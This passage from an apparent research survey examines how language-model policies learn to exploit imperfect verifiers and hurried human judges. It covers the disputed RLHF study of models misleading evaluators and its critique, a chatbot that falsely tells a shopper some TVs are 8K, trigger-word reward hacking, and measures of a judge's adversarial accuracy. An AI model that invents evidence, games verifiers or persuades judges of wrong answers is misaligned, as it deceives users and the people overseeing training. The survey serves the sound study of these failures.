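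A fairly small amount of outside information may be enough to keep a model from learning to exploit a verifier's errors. In the digit experiment, Moya and colleagues checked a random quarter of the accepted answers and trained the policy away from the wrong ones, adjusting this correction so that it didn't slow the growth in acceptance. Correctness reached 95.2%, compared with 2.2% without checks and 97.2% when they checked every accepted answer. Li and colleagues found that the choice of answers to check also matters. In their programming task, they started with the groups that had the fewest accepted answers, where training reinforces an undetected exploit most strongly. Cheating fell to nearly zero within about ten steps. When they checked groups in random order, between 36% and 52% of answers still involved cheating late in training, and the checks used about twice as many labels.

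Less frequent checks may not be enough once a policy has an easy exploit. Gupta and Joshi report that in the arithmetic task, using the perfect verifier at every tenth step meant that training was delayed instead of reaching a plateau, but preventing a collapse required using it at every second step. Even then, the policy kept producing the trigger. All of these methods rely on a stronger check that the policy can't fool. For essays and long arguments, that check is usually a person, whom a policy may also learn to persuade.

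## Human judges and the disputed study of training on feedback

People judge answers too, and much of language model training depends on their approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a policy trains against a reward model that has learned from people's ratings or comparisons of answers. The reward model may share those people's weaknesses, so the policy could still learn to write wrong answers that people accept. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported that this happens in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. The paper appeared at a leading conference in 2025, and a critique has since found serious problems with how the team trained its models.

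### Reading and programming against the clock

In the reading task, a small model, Llama-2-7B, answered questions on passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). For each question, the model had to choose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and argue for its choice. The reference labels came from three to five people who had no time limit. In the programming task, another small model wrote Python programs. A program counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's tests, 34 on average.

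Wen and colleagues trained the reading model separately against two reward models. The task-specific one was trained on people's verdicts on arguments about such passages, and the general one on the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots. For programming, they watched people check programs and found that people write 2.4 simple tests on average, so they rewarded any program that passed its problem's two easiest tests. This rule agreed with human verdicts almost as well as people agreed with one another (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

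They then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python, and paid them more for correct verdicts. The readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. The students had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests. None of them knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Set-up | Wrong verdicts | False acceptance rate | Increase in false acceptance |
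|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 24.1 points |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 23.5 points |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | 18.3 points |

The increases of 24.1% and 18.3% in the paper's abstract are percentage points. The relative increases are about 59% and 62%. People approved of the models' answers more often, although the models hardly got more accurate.

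The false acceptance rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the rise. That leaves roughly 100 questions per set-up, enough that a rise of this size is unlikely to be due to chance. Less effort from the evaluators doesn't explain it either, since the readers used their full three minutes in both conditions and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

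Even before RLHF, the readers were not very good judges. A 5,000-token passage takes around 15 minutes to read at an ordinary speed, so they could read perhaps a fifth of it in the time they had. After the language model was trained against the task-specific reward model, more than 50% of the readers' verdicts were wrong, which is worse than guessing between the two options.

Wen and colleagues also examined how training changed the answers. The arguments contained more believable invented evidence and contradicted themselves less often. The programs were harder to read and had fewer of the obvious slips that people look for first. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the reference tests. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the reference tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

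An automatic detector that read a model's internal activations didn't help. It had almost perfectly identified bad programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to sabotage code, but it did little better than chance on the RLHF model's wrong programs. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), which builds on this result, warns against concluding too much from such a failure, because the signal may exist in a form that a detector trained on another task can't pick up.

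### The missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the study's code. They had planned to build on the study, but noticed that their copies of the trained reading model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

The code gave the policy only the first few hundred tokens of each passage. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the questions could still be answered from the shortened passages, and it classified 86% to 88% of them as unanswerable. A policy that got every answerable question right and guessed on the rest would be correct only about 56% of the time, unless the wording of the questions hinted at the answers.

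The reward models had even less information. They received the question, the two options and the policy's argument, but none of the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it. This gave a policy that couldn't find the answer a strong incentive to invent evidence.

The programming task had a milder version of the problem. The study's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that evaluators found hard to read. But most of the descriptions were complete, so the policy could often have written a correct program. The reward is also easier to defend, because it was modeled on what people had done. The programming result is therefore the stronger part of the study, although it comes from only ten evaluators and the increase in their errors was barely statistically significant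 (p = 0.049).

### The rerun

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model. They gave both the policy and the reward model the full passage, which required a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B, that can handle longer texts. They also had the policy reason before choosing an answer rather than after, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original study it had stayed near 50%. The reward rose along with accuracy, so they found no sign of reward hacking.

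They attribute the original reward hacking entirely to the missing text, but their own check doesn't support this. When they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward hacking did not return. The newer model or the new instructions must therefore have been enough to remove it, at least under their definition, which requires reward to rise while accuracy falls. This definition would miss a policy that kept guessing and only got better at defending its guesses, which is much of what the original study was about.

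Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. They say computing costs limited them, since each run needed eight high-end processors for about three days. So nobody knows whether people would accept more or fewer of the retrained model's wrong answers. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on users' ratings. But they doubt that the study shows how strong the effect is in ordinary RLHF, where hired annotators give the feedback.

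### Whether the restrictions were part of the design

Wen and colleagues replied, in a statement accompanying the critique's first version (December 2025), that the limited information was part of the design. They argued that people with little time can't check a long article either, so a reward model that can't see the article imitates realistic supervision. They also pointed out that they had never instructed the model to deceive anyone, and that shortened inputs are common in training software.

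The reply gives a good reason to limit what the reward model sees, since it stands in for a hurried judge, but not to hide most of the passage from the policy, which has to answer. Even for the reward model, the restriction was harsher than the one it was supposed to imitate, because the human readers could look things up in the passage.

The paper didn't make the restrictions clear. A table in its appendix omits the passage from the reward model's inputs. But it also omits the passage from the policy's inputs, although the policy was given the beginning, so a reader could easily have taken the omission as shorthand. The main text describes the training as a standard RLHF pipeline.

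People who had the passage in front of them accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers from a policy that had learned to satisfy a judge without access to the passage. This is still good evidence that habits that earn high scores from a reward model can also persuade hurried people, but it is poor evidence that RLHF usually teaches such habits.

An additional experiment by Wen and colleagues supports this interpretation. When they trained models on the reference labels instead of the imperfect rewards, the false acceptance rate rose much less. On the reading task, the models became more accurate, but their arguments were unconvincing and evaluators often chose "unsure".

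### The policy's chance of being right

The dispute shows that a false acceptance rate for people means little without a description of the conditions. For a person who has time t and information s, and a policy π that writes the answers, it is

$$F(t,s,\pi)=P\big(V_{t,s}(q,a)=1 \mid c(q,a)=0\big), \qquad a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid q)$$

If a share p of the policy's answers are correct, the share of all answers that are wrong and accepted is (1 − p)F. That share can fall even as the policy gets more persuasive. With the general reward model, F rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. If accuracy had stayed at 50%, the share of answers that were wrong and accepted would have risen from 23% to 35%. If accuracy had instead risen from 49% to 72%, as in the rerun, it would have fallen from 24% to 20%. A user would then accept fewer wrong answers overall, but would catch a smaller fraction of the wrong answers they saw.

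The policy's ability also affects what it learns. When it can find the right answer and the judge can recognize one, answering correctly is a good way to earn a reward, but a policy that can only guess has to rely on how it presents its answers.

### What the judge can check

A policy that has all the facts can still learn to mislead a judge who lacks them. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise shoppers. The chatbot always saw a table with the features and prices of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. A larger language model played the customer, chose a product and rated the service.

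The researchers scored the customer's actual outcome as −1 for buying a product without the required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product, depending on its price. When customers gave ratings straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training but this score fell below zero, so customers would have done better to buy nothing. In one example, the chatbot told a customer who wanted an 8K television that two of the models had this resolution, when none did.

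Liang and colleagues then let the simulated customer find out whether the product met the requirement before giving a rating, and satisfaction and the real score rose together. In an online study, people also made better choices with chatbots trained this way and were more satisfied with them. The training feedback came from a simulated customer, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly a policy would learn to mislead real ones. But it avoids the main flaw in the reading experiment, because this policy could have given truthful answers.

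Fake citations exploit the same gap. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* points out that someone has to check an answer's citations to tell whether it is really sourced or only looks that way, and that developers skip this laborious step when they collect preferences.

People also need to find out whether their earlier verdicts were right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer hard two-option questions about science, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with an AI assistant for up to five minutes each. In the first four discussions, the assistant always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. The researchers then measured how often the assistant persuaded participants in the fifth.

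| | Assistant had always been right | Assistant had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People learned the correct answer after each discussion | 67% | 21% |
| People never learned the correct answers | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, people didn't learn to distrust the assistant that was always wrong, and Jones and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of assistant were equally persuasive. The researchers had only prompted the assistants to argue for a given side, so training them to win human approval could make them even more persuasive. Annotators who rate thousands of answers without learning which were correct are in much the same position as the people in the table's bottom row.

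### How long the judge can look

Nobody in the RLHF dispute varied the time limit, so the study can't show how much of the false acceptance rate was due to haste. An older experiment with pictures suggests that time can matter a lot. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, altered photographs so that ten image classifiers would confuse, for example, cats with dogs. They first blurred the classifiers' inputs roughly as the human eye does. No brightness value could change by more than 32 levels out of 255 (40 in one test), so this was an ordinary norm-ball attack, though a large and visible one.

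Thirty-eight people saw pictures for about 63 milliseconds each, followed by flickering patterns that cut short further processing, and chose between two classes for each picture. They made more mistakes on the altered pictures than on the originals or on control pictures, to which the researchers had added the same changes upside down. The extra mistakes therefore came from how the changes fitted the picture, not just from added noise. When neither option was right, as when people had to label an altered aeroplane a cat or a dog, they were more likely to choose the class that the attack had aimed for.

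People with unlimited time generally weren't fooled, but the altered pictures still had some effect on them. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports that people without a time limit confused cats and dogs in 13.5% of altered pictures and 8.9% of control pictures. The researchers caution that the changes may simply have hidden important parts of some animals. In other experiments, people compared two altered versions of one photograph and chose, say, the more cat-like. They chose the version that classifiers rated as more cat-like slightly more often than chance, even when no brightness value had changed by more than two levels. This small bias in a forced choice doesn't mean that anyone mistook the picture for a cat.

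Elsayed and colleagues could say that hurried people were wrong because people with more time had supplied the correct labels. They note that studying attacks on people who have no time limit would require a better source of truth than human labels. Programs can be checked with test suites, and advice about a purchase can be checked against how the purchase turned out. The reading task had only a panel of people with more time, much like the panel in the bird-or-bicycle contest, and a good enough false argument could fool them too.

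## Definitions of a judge's adversarial accuracy compared

The eight cases differ in what the attacker may submit, how much effort the attacker can put in, who supplies the reference labels, and what the tester counts.

| Case | What the attacker may submit | Who attacks | Budget | Who supplies the reference label | Can the judge abstain? | Number reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird-or-bicycle contest (Brown and colleagues) | Any clear picture of a bird or a bicycle | Teams with full access to the model | Ten images a day per team, for 90 days | At least three people, who must all agree | Yes | Whether anyone broke the defence |
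| Generated digits (Song and colleagues) | Any image from one generator | A search over the generator's input | 1,000 misclassified images per digit | Majority of five crowd workers | No | Share of those images that show the intended digit |
| Guarantee with abstention (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Any inputs | Someone who knows the classifier and the correct rule | A batch as large as the training set | The correct rule, from a known class | Yes | Errors on the attacker's inputs and abstentions on ordinary ones |
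| Injury filter (Ziegler and colleagues) | Any short story passage in a fixed format | Paid contractors | Working hours | Two people, and a third if they disagree | No | Minutes per success |
| Reworded answers (Wu and colleagues) | 28 listed alterations | Fixed rules, the same for every model | One pass through the list | The original benchmark | No | Ranking accuracy before and after |
| Trained attacker (Bukharin and colleagues) | Any answer | A language model trained against the target | About 192 GPU-hours, then four answers per question | A larger reward model, people or language models | No | Share of questions on which the attack succeeds |
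| Verifiers in training (Egashira and colleagues) | Any answer | The policy | 500 steps of 256 answers | An exact calculation | No | Accuracy after training |
| Hurried people (Wen and colleagues) | Any argument or program | A policy trained on imitation human feedback | One training run | People without a time limit, or software tests | Yes, by answering "unsure" | False acceptance rate before and after training |

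Each entry in the last column measures something different, so the entries can't be used to rank the eight judges by robustness. But five definitions cover most of what the testers wanted to know. In the formulas below, V(q, a) is the judge's verdict as before (1 to accept, 0 to reject), now with ⊥ for abstaining, and c(q, a) is the reference label.

### Accuracy over a listed set of changes

A tester can write down m ways of altering an answer, t₁ to tₘ, and average the judge's accuracy over them:

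$$\text{Acc}_T(V)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}P\big[V(q,t_i(a))=c(q,t_i(a))\big]$$

A judge's average accuracy over m changes to each answer measures how it handles those changes and guarantees nothing about others. A stricter measure gives credit for an answer only if the judge is right about all m altered versions. For example, if a judge errs independently on 5% of the versions produced by each of 28 changes, its average accuracy is 95%, but it is right about all 28 versions for only 24% of answers.

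Such tests take little labeling effort because the rules can supply the labels. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) uses this approach to test programs that compare a mathematical answer with a reference. If the program rejects a rewrite that is mathematically identical to the reference, or accepts one with a different value, it has certainly made an error, and no person has to confirm it.

In an audit in Gupta and Joshi's survey, four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewrites. Two configurations of one library disagreed on almost half of them. The audit also found a configuration that accepted answers off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more. A published accuracy therefore describes one configuration of a checker, and *Where the Verifier Fails* notes that researchers almost never report which one they used.

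A high score can mislead if the developers knew the list of changes used in the test, because they could have trained the judge on them. It can also mislead if a real attacker makes a change that isn't on the list.

### Worst-case false acceptance

One could instead ask whether any wrong answer at all would get past the judge:

$$F_{\max}(V)=\mathbb{E}_q\Big[\max_{a:\,c(q,a)=0}\mathbf{1}\{V(q,a)=1\}\Big]$$

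This is the share of questions for which at least one wrong answer, among all possible texts, fools the judge. A value of zero would be the strongest guarantee available, since it covers every attacker and every budget. Testing can find a wrong answer that fools the judge, but no number of failed attacks proves that none exists, so establishing a value of zero takes a mathematical proof about the judge.

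This is a reasonable demand for proof checkers. Lean, for example, is a language for writing mathematics in which a small program, the kernel, checks every step. If the kernel works correctly, it never accepts a proof that fails to establish the formal statement, however long someone searches for such a proof.

The guarantee covers only the formal statement, and the kernel can't check whether that statement correctly translates the original question. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five benchmarks of formal mathematics that reported 4,833 problems, 398 of them with a mechanical proof. Some statements were trivially true, which made scores too high, and others were impossible to prove, which made scores too low. In another system, a program translated answers into formal statements before trying to prove them, and 84.5% of the answers it accepted were correct. A policy that can influence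 the translation could exploit errors in it even if the kernel is perfect.

Aksu (2026), in *Maestro Order*, argues that any check that executes a specification, such as a software test, keeps the same false acceptance rate when someone optimizes against it. This overstates the reliability of tests, which cover only some of a program's behaviour. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, an attacker looked for incorrect repairs to real software that would still pass the tests. It found one on 18.4% of the sampled tasks with a single attempt and on 28.5% with repeated attempts, because searching longer exposed more gaps in the same tests.

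For learned judges, the worst case is nearly always bad, so we learn little from it. Gupta and Joshi report that an attack using a judge's own output probabilities pushed false acceptance rates above 90% in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. The worst-case rates could be higher, because the attack tried only some of the possible texts.

But learned judges differ a great deal in how easy they are to fool. In another experiment in the survey, researchers submitted answers with no content, such as a single symbol or a stock opening phrase. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of them and OpenAI's o1 accepted 6.0%. Both models are old, but a user would care about this difference. If a long enough search could fool both models on every question, both would get the same score on the worst-case measure.

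### Accuracy against a stated attacker and budget

To distinguish such judges, a tester can limit the attacker's effort instead of the size of the change. With 𝒜_B as the attackers of a given kind whose effort stays within a budget B,

$$\text{Adv}_B(V)=\min_{A\in\mathcal{A}_B}\;\mathbb{E}_q\Big[\mathbf{1}\{V(q,A(q,V))=c(q,A(q,V))\}\Big]$$

This figure can only fall as the budget grows. If the attackers submit only wrong answers and the judge never abstains, it can't fall below one minus the worst-case false acceptance. The guarantee covers every attacker of the stated kind, but a tester can run only a few of them. The measured figure is therefore an upper limit on the true one, as it was for norm balls, and may be far too high. The reward model that Bukharin and colleagues attacked withstood every word-substitution attack by their strict criterion, but their trained attacker beat it every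 time.

The budget can be measured in answers, verdicts the attacker sees, training steps, divergence from a starting policy, or hours of human work. Only some of these convert into one another. No formula converts divergence into hours of human work, but the number of answers can put a limit on divergence. If a policy writes N answers and submits the one that scores highest, the KL divergence from its usual answers is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.8 for 16 answers and 3.6 for 100.

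A tester can also report the budget an attacker needs for one success, which Ziegler and colleagues measured in minutes. They proposed this partly because preventing every failure may be impossible and very low failure rates are hard to measure directly. This measure still requires skilled attackers and someone to label every apparent success.

### A worked example with repeated tries

Clean accuracy doesn't determine how a judge will do against an attacker who can try again. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 5% of ordinary wrong answers. Let f(q) be the share it accepts on question q, so that f(q) averages 5%. An attacker who submits N wrong answers to one question, chosen independently, gets at least one accepted with probability

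$$P_N=\mathbb{E}_q\big[1-(1-f(q))^N\big]$$

The result depends on how the errors are spread over the questions.

| Where the judge's errors are | 1 try | 16 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of wrong answers to every question | 5% | 56% | 99.4% |
| 10% of wrong answers to half of the questions | 5% | 41% | 50% |
| 50% of wrong answers to a tenth of the questions | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| Every wrong answer to 5% of the questions | 5% | 5% | 5% |

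All four judges have the same false acceptance rate on ordinary answers, and if they treat correct answers alike, they have the same clean accuracy. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) uses the single-question formula to calculate how often repeated tries get past a verifier, assuming the tries are independent. That assumption fits the top row, while the bottom row is closer to a set of programming problems in which a few have faulty tests. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies such errors, which stay with a particular task however often a policy tries it.

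To find out which row applies, a tester has to submit many wrong answers to each question. A thousand questions with one wrong answer each would give 5% for all four judges.

Even the top row can understate the danger, because real attackers learn from one question to the next. Suppose the accepted 5% are exactly the wrong answers that contain a certain phrase. An attacker who notices this can add the phrase to every wrong answer and succeed on every question on the first try. Ray found that the wrong answers that faulty verifiers accepted formed structured regions like this, which a simple search could find.

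Repeated tries also cause trouble when nobody is attacking. Suppose the judge accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones on each question, and an honest user keeps asking a model for new answers until the judge accepts one. Aksu shows that acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by the ratio of the two acceptance rates, which is 20 here. About 95% of accepted answers are then correct on a question that the model gets right half of the time, but only about 17% are correct on one that it gets right 1% of the time.

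More tries don't help with this, because they make the judge more likely to accept something but don't change the share of accepted answers that are correct. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same pattern in mathematics problems. When human experts rechecked accepted solutions, the share of wrong ones rose with the number of samples a problem had needed, and language-model judges underestimated that share.

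### What zero successes in 300 attempts supports

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of no success in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still give a 5% chance of seeing no success is

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

A tester who sees no successes in 300 attempts can say with 95% confidence that this attacker succeeds in at most about 0.99% of attempts.

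Even at a rate of 1%, an attacker with 100 independent tries would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. One training step in Egashira and colleagues' experiments involved 256 answers. If all of them were attacks, a judge with the same rate would have a 92% chance of wrongly accepting at least one. To support the claim that the rate is below one in a million, a tester would need about three million attempts without a success.

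The attempts also have to be independent. If a contractor tries the same trick 300 times and changes only the names, the tester learns about only one trick. If a judge's errors are concentrated on particular questions, ten attempts on each of 30 questions provide little more evidence than one attempt on each.

The limit also applies only to the attacker who made the attempts. The original injury filter almost never missed an injury in ordinary text, but contractors could find one it missed within minutes.

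### Errors on attacks and abstentions on ordinary answers

If the judge may abstain, a tester needs the two rates that Goldwasser and colleagues use in PQ learning, here written for a judge:

$$\text{err}_A(V)=P\big[V(q,A(q,V))\notin\{\bot,\;c(q,A(q,V))\}\big],\qquad \text{rej}_P(V)=P_{(q,a)\sim P}\big[V(q,a)=\bot\big]$$

This definition pairs the judge's error rate on the attacker's answers with its abstention rate on ordinary answers from a source P. PQ learning limits the sum of the two rates for any test inputs, but only under assumptions that judges of text rarely meet. Without such a guarantee, the rates apply only to the attacker and the ordinary answers in the test. Measuring them requires labels for the attacker's answers and a good sample of ordinary answers, which don't need labels.

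If the attacker submits only wrong answers, a judge that rejects everything scores perfectly under both definitions, so a tester should also report how many correct answers the judge rejects.

An average rejection rate can also hide a much higher rate for one group. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using their method where the training data leave out a group of people, because the classifier may abstain mostly on that group. For example, a judge that abstains on 2% of all essays might abstain on a large share of those written by non-native speakers.

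### True quality after optimization

A developer who uses a judge to supply rewards mainly wants to know how good the policy will be afterwards. Let π(V, B) be the policy that results from optimizing against V with budget B. Its true quality is

$$Q_B(V)=\mathbb{E}_{q,\;a\sim\pi(V,B)}\big[c(q,a)\big]$$

where c can also be a graded score. This counts the judge's errors only to the extent that the policy exploits them or that they hold back its learning. Bukharin and colleagues make a related argument, calling the time until reward hacking starts the only known reliable way to measure a reward model's robustness. They add that checking for it with human evaluation is costly and that small failures can easily go undetected.

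The result applies only to the policy and training set-up tested. A policy that is too weak to find an exploit, or that never writes the trigger, will make a bad judge look good. A judge that gives every answer the same score also does no damage, because the policy learns nothing from it and doesn't change. A tester should therefore compare the result with both the starting policy and one trained on the best available labels. Audits that need less compute, such as measuring selection error, can reveal a problem before training but don't reliably predict how large it will be.

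How the tester samples the answers matters as well. The table gives Egashira and colleagues' results for their Qwen model on sums.

| Verifier used in training | A single answer is correct | At least one of 16 answers is correct |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6% | 86.2% |
| Perfect | 85.6% | 91.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right value | 69.2% | 87.4% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 90.0% |

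The verifier with a trigger word was almost as good as a perfect one by the measure in the right-hand column, but 21 points worse for a user who reads one answer. The untrained model's score also rose from 20.6% to 53.3% when the researchers made its sampling less random, so some of the apparent benefit of training depends on that setting.

### Best-of-N selection with a learned verifier and with execution

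Best-of-N selection is a cheaper way to measure quality after optimization, because it needs no training. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, used it to compare learned verifiers with running the code. Each task had a hidden program, and a candidate's true score was the share of test inputs on which it gave the same output. A verifier picked its favourite of N candidates. They then divided the true score of its choice by the true score of the best candidate according to execution:

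$$\text{Snd@}N=\frac{\mathbb{E}[c(\text{candidate the verifier picks from }N)]}{\mathbb{E}[c(\text{candidate execution picks from }N)]}$$

They call this soundness under pressure. The first test had 60 tasks in a language with six instructions, and the verifier was a simple statistical model that looked at which instructions a program contained. The second test had up to 120 tasks and about ten billion possible programs, and it added a stronger verifier.

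| Test | Verifier | True score of its choice | Snd@N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, N = 2,048 | Simple | 0.104 | 13% |
| Small, N = 2,048 | Execution | 0.831 | 100% |
| Large, N = 4,096 | Simple | 0.184 | 32% |
| Large, N = 4,096 | Stronger | 0.357 | 59% |

In the small test, the true score of the simple verifier's choice peaked at around 512 candidates and then fell, even though the verifier's own score for it kept rising. Reddy M and Karmakar call this a collapse. But the choice's true score was still 0.104, slightly above a random candidate's 0.079, so the selection had become nearly useless rather than harmful.

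The collapse didn't replicate in the larger test. The simple verifier had been predicted to collapse there too, but its true score levelled off, peaking at 0.191 and ending at 0.184. The stronger verifier was still improving at 4,096 candidates. In both tests, the learned verifiers fell further behind execution as N grew. The experiment therefore supports the conclusion that a learned verifier wastes a growing share of the extra candidates. It doesn't show that enough selection will make any learned verifier's choices worse.

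Correlation with the true score on ordinary candidates was a poor guide to these results. If both scores followed bell curves, a verifier with a correlation of 0.5 would achieve half of what execution does. The simple verifier had roughly this correlation in the larger test but achieved about a third. When language models judged real programs without running them, a judge with a correlation of about 0.12 achieved 74% with 32 candidates. Selection depends on how a judge ranks the candidates near the top, which a correlation over all candidates hardly measures. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar theoretical result that tests with few samples can't predict the accuracy a verifier will allow with many.

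On one set of programming problems, the soundness of the weaker of two language-model judges fell from 84% with two candidates to 73% with 32. The stronger judge's fell from 86% to 82%, which could be chance. These figures come from only 60 problems, half of the set, because problems where every candidate got the same true score were excluded. Including them would have made both judges look better, since no judge can choose badly among equally good candidates. The ratio can also fall while the true score rises, as it did for the stronger verifier in the larger test, so a tester should report both.

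Reddy M and Karmakar also trained a small language model with reinforcement learning, using a learned reward model that they never updated. The language model's average reward rose from 0.44 to 0.62, while the share of tests its programs passed peaked at 0.62 and ended at 0.06. The final pass rate was 0.40 when they instead refitted the reward model every 25 steps, using true scores from running a tenth of the recent programs. This is strong evidence that the fixed reward model failed, but it comes from one run per method. Even the run that used execution as its reward fell from a peak of 0.69 to 0.46, so part of the decline may have had other causes.

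Best-of-N tests are cheap because a tester can score one large pool of candidates and draw smaller samples from it for every lower N. The language-model comparison took about 35,000 calls to commercial models, which cost tens of dollars. But best-of-N can only select from answers the model already writes, whereas training can shift a policy towards answers it rarely wrote before.

### What a claim of adversarial accuracy must state

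Gupta and Joshi's survey ends with a list of things that studies of training with verifiers should report. Their items on verifier errors and training, together with the problems above, suggest that any claim about a judge's adversarial accuracy should state:

1. The judge's exact version, instructions, settings and cut-off score, and whether any of them changed during the test.
2. The questions, and what the attacker was allowed to submit.
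3. Who or what attacked, what the attacker knew about the judge, and whether the attacker could adapt to its verdicts.
4. The budget, including the number of tries per question, any training or practice beforehand, and the attempts that failed.
5. Who supplied the reference labels, how often they were wrong or disagreed on the attacker's answers, and what happened to unclear cases.
6. What counted as a success, and out of what total.
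7. How often the judge accepted correct answers, and how often it abstained on ordinary answers and on attacks.
8. How many of the questions and attempts were independent, with a confidence interval, or an upper limit if no attack succeeded.
9. For a judge that supplies rewards, its error rates on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training, and the policy's true quality before training, at its best and at the end. The claim should also say how many policies and training runs the figures come from, and which separate judge, if any, measured the true quality.
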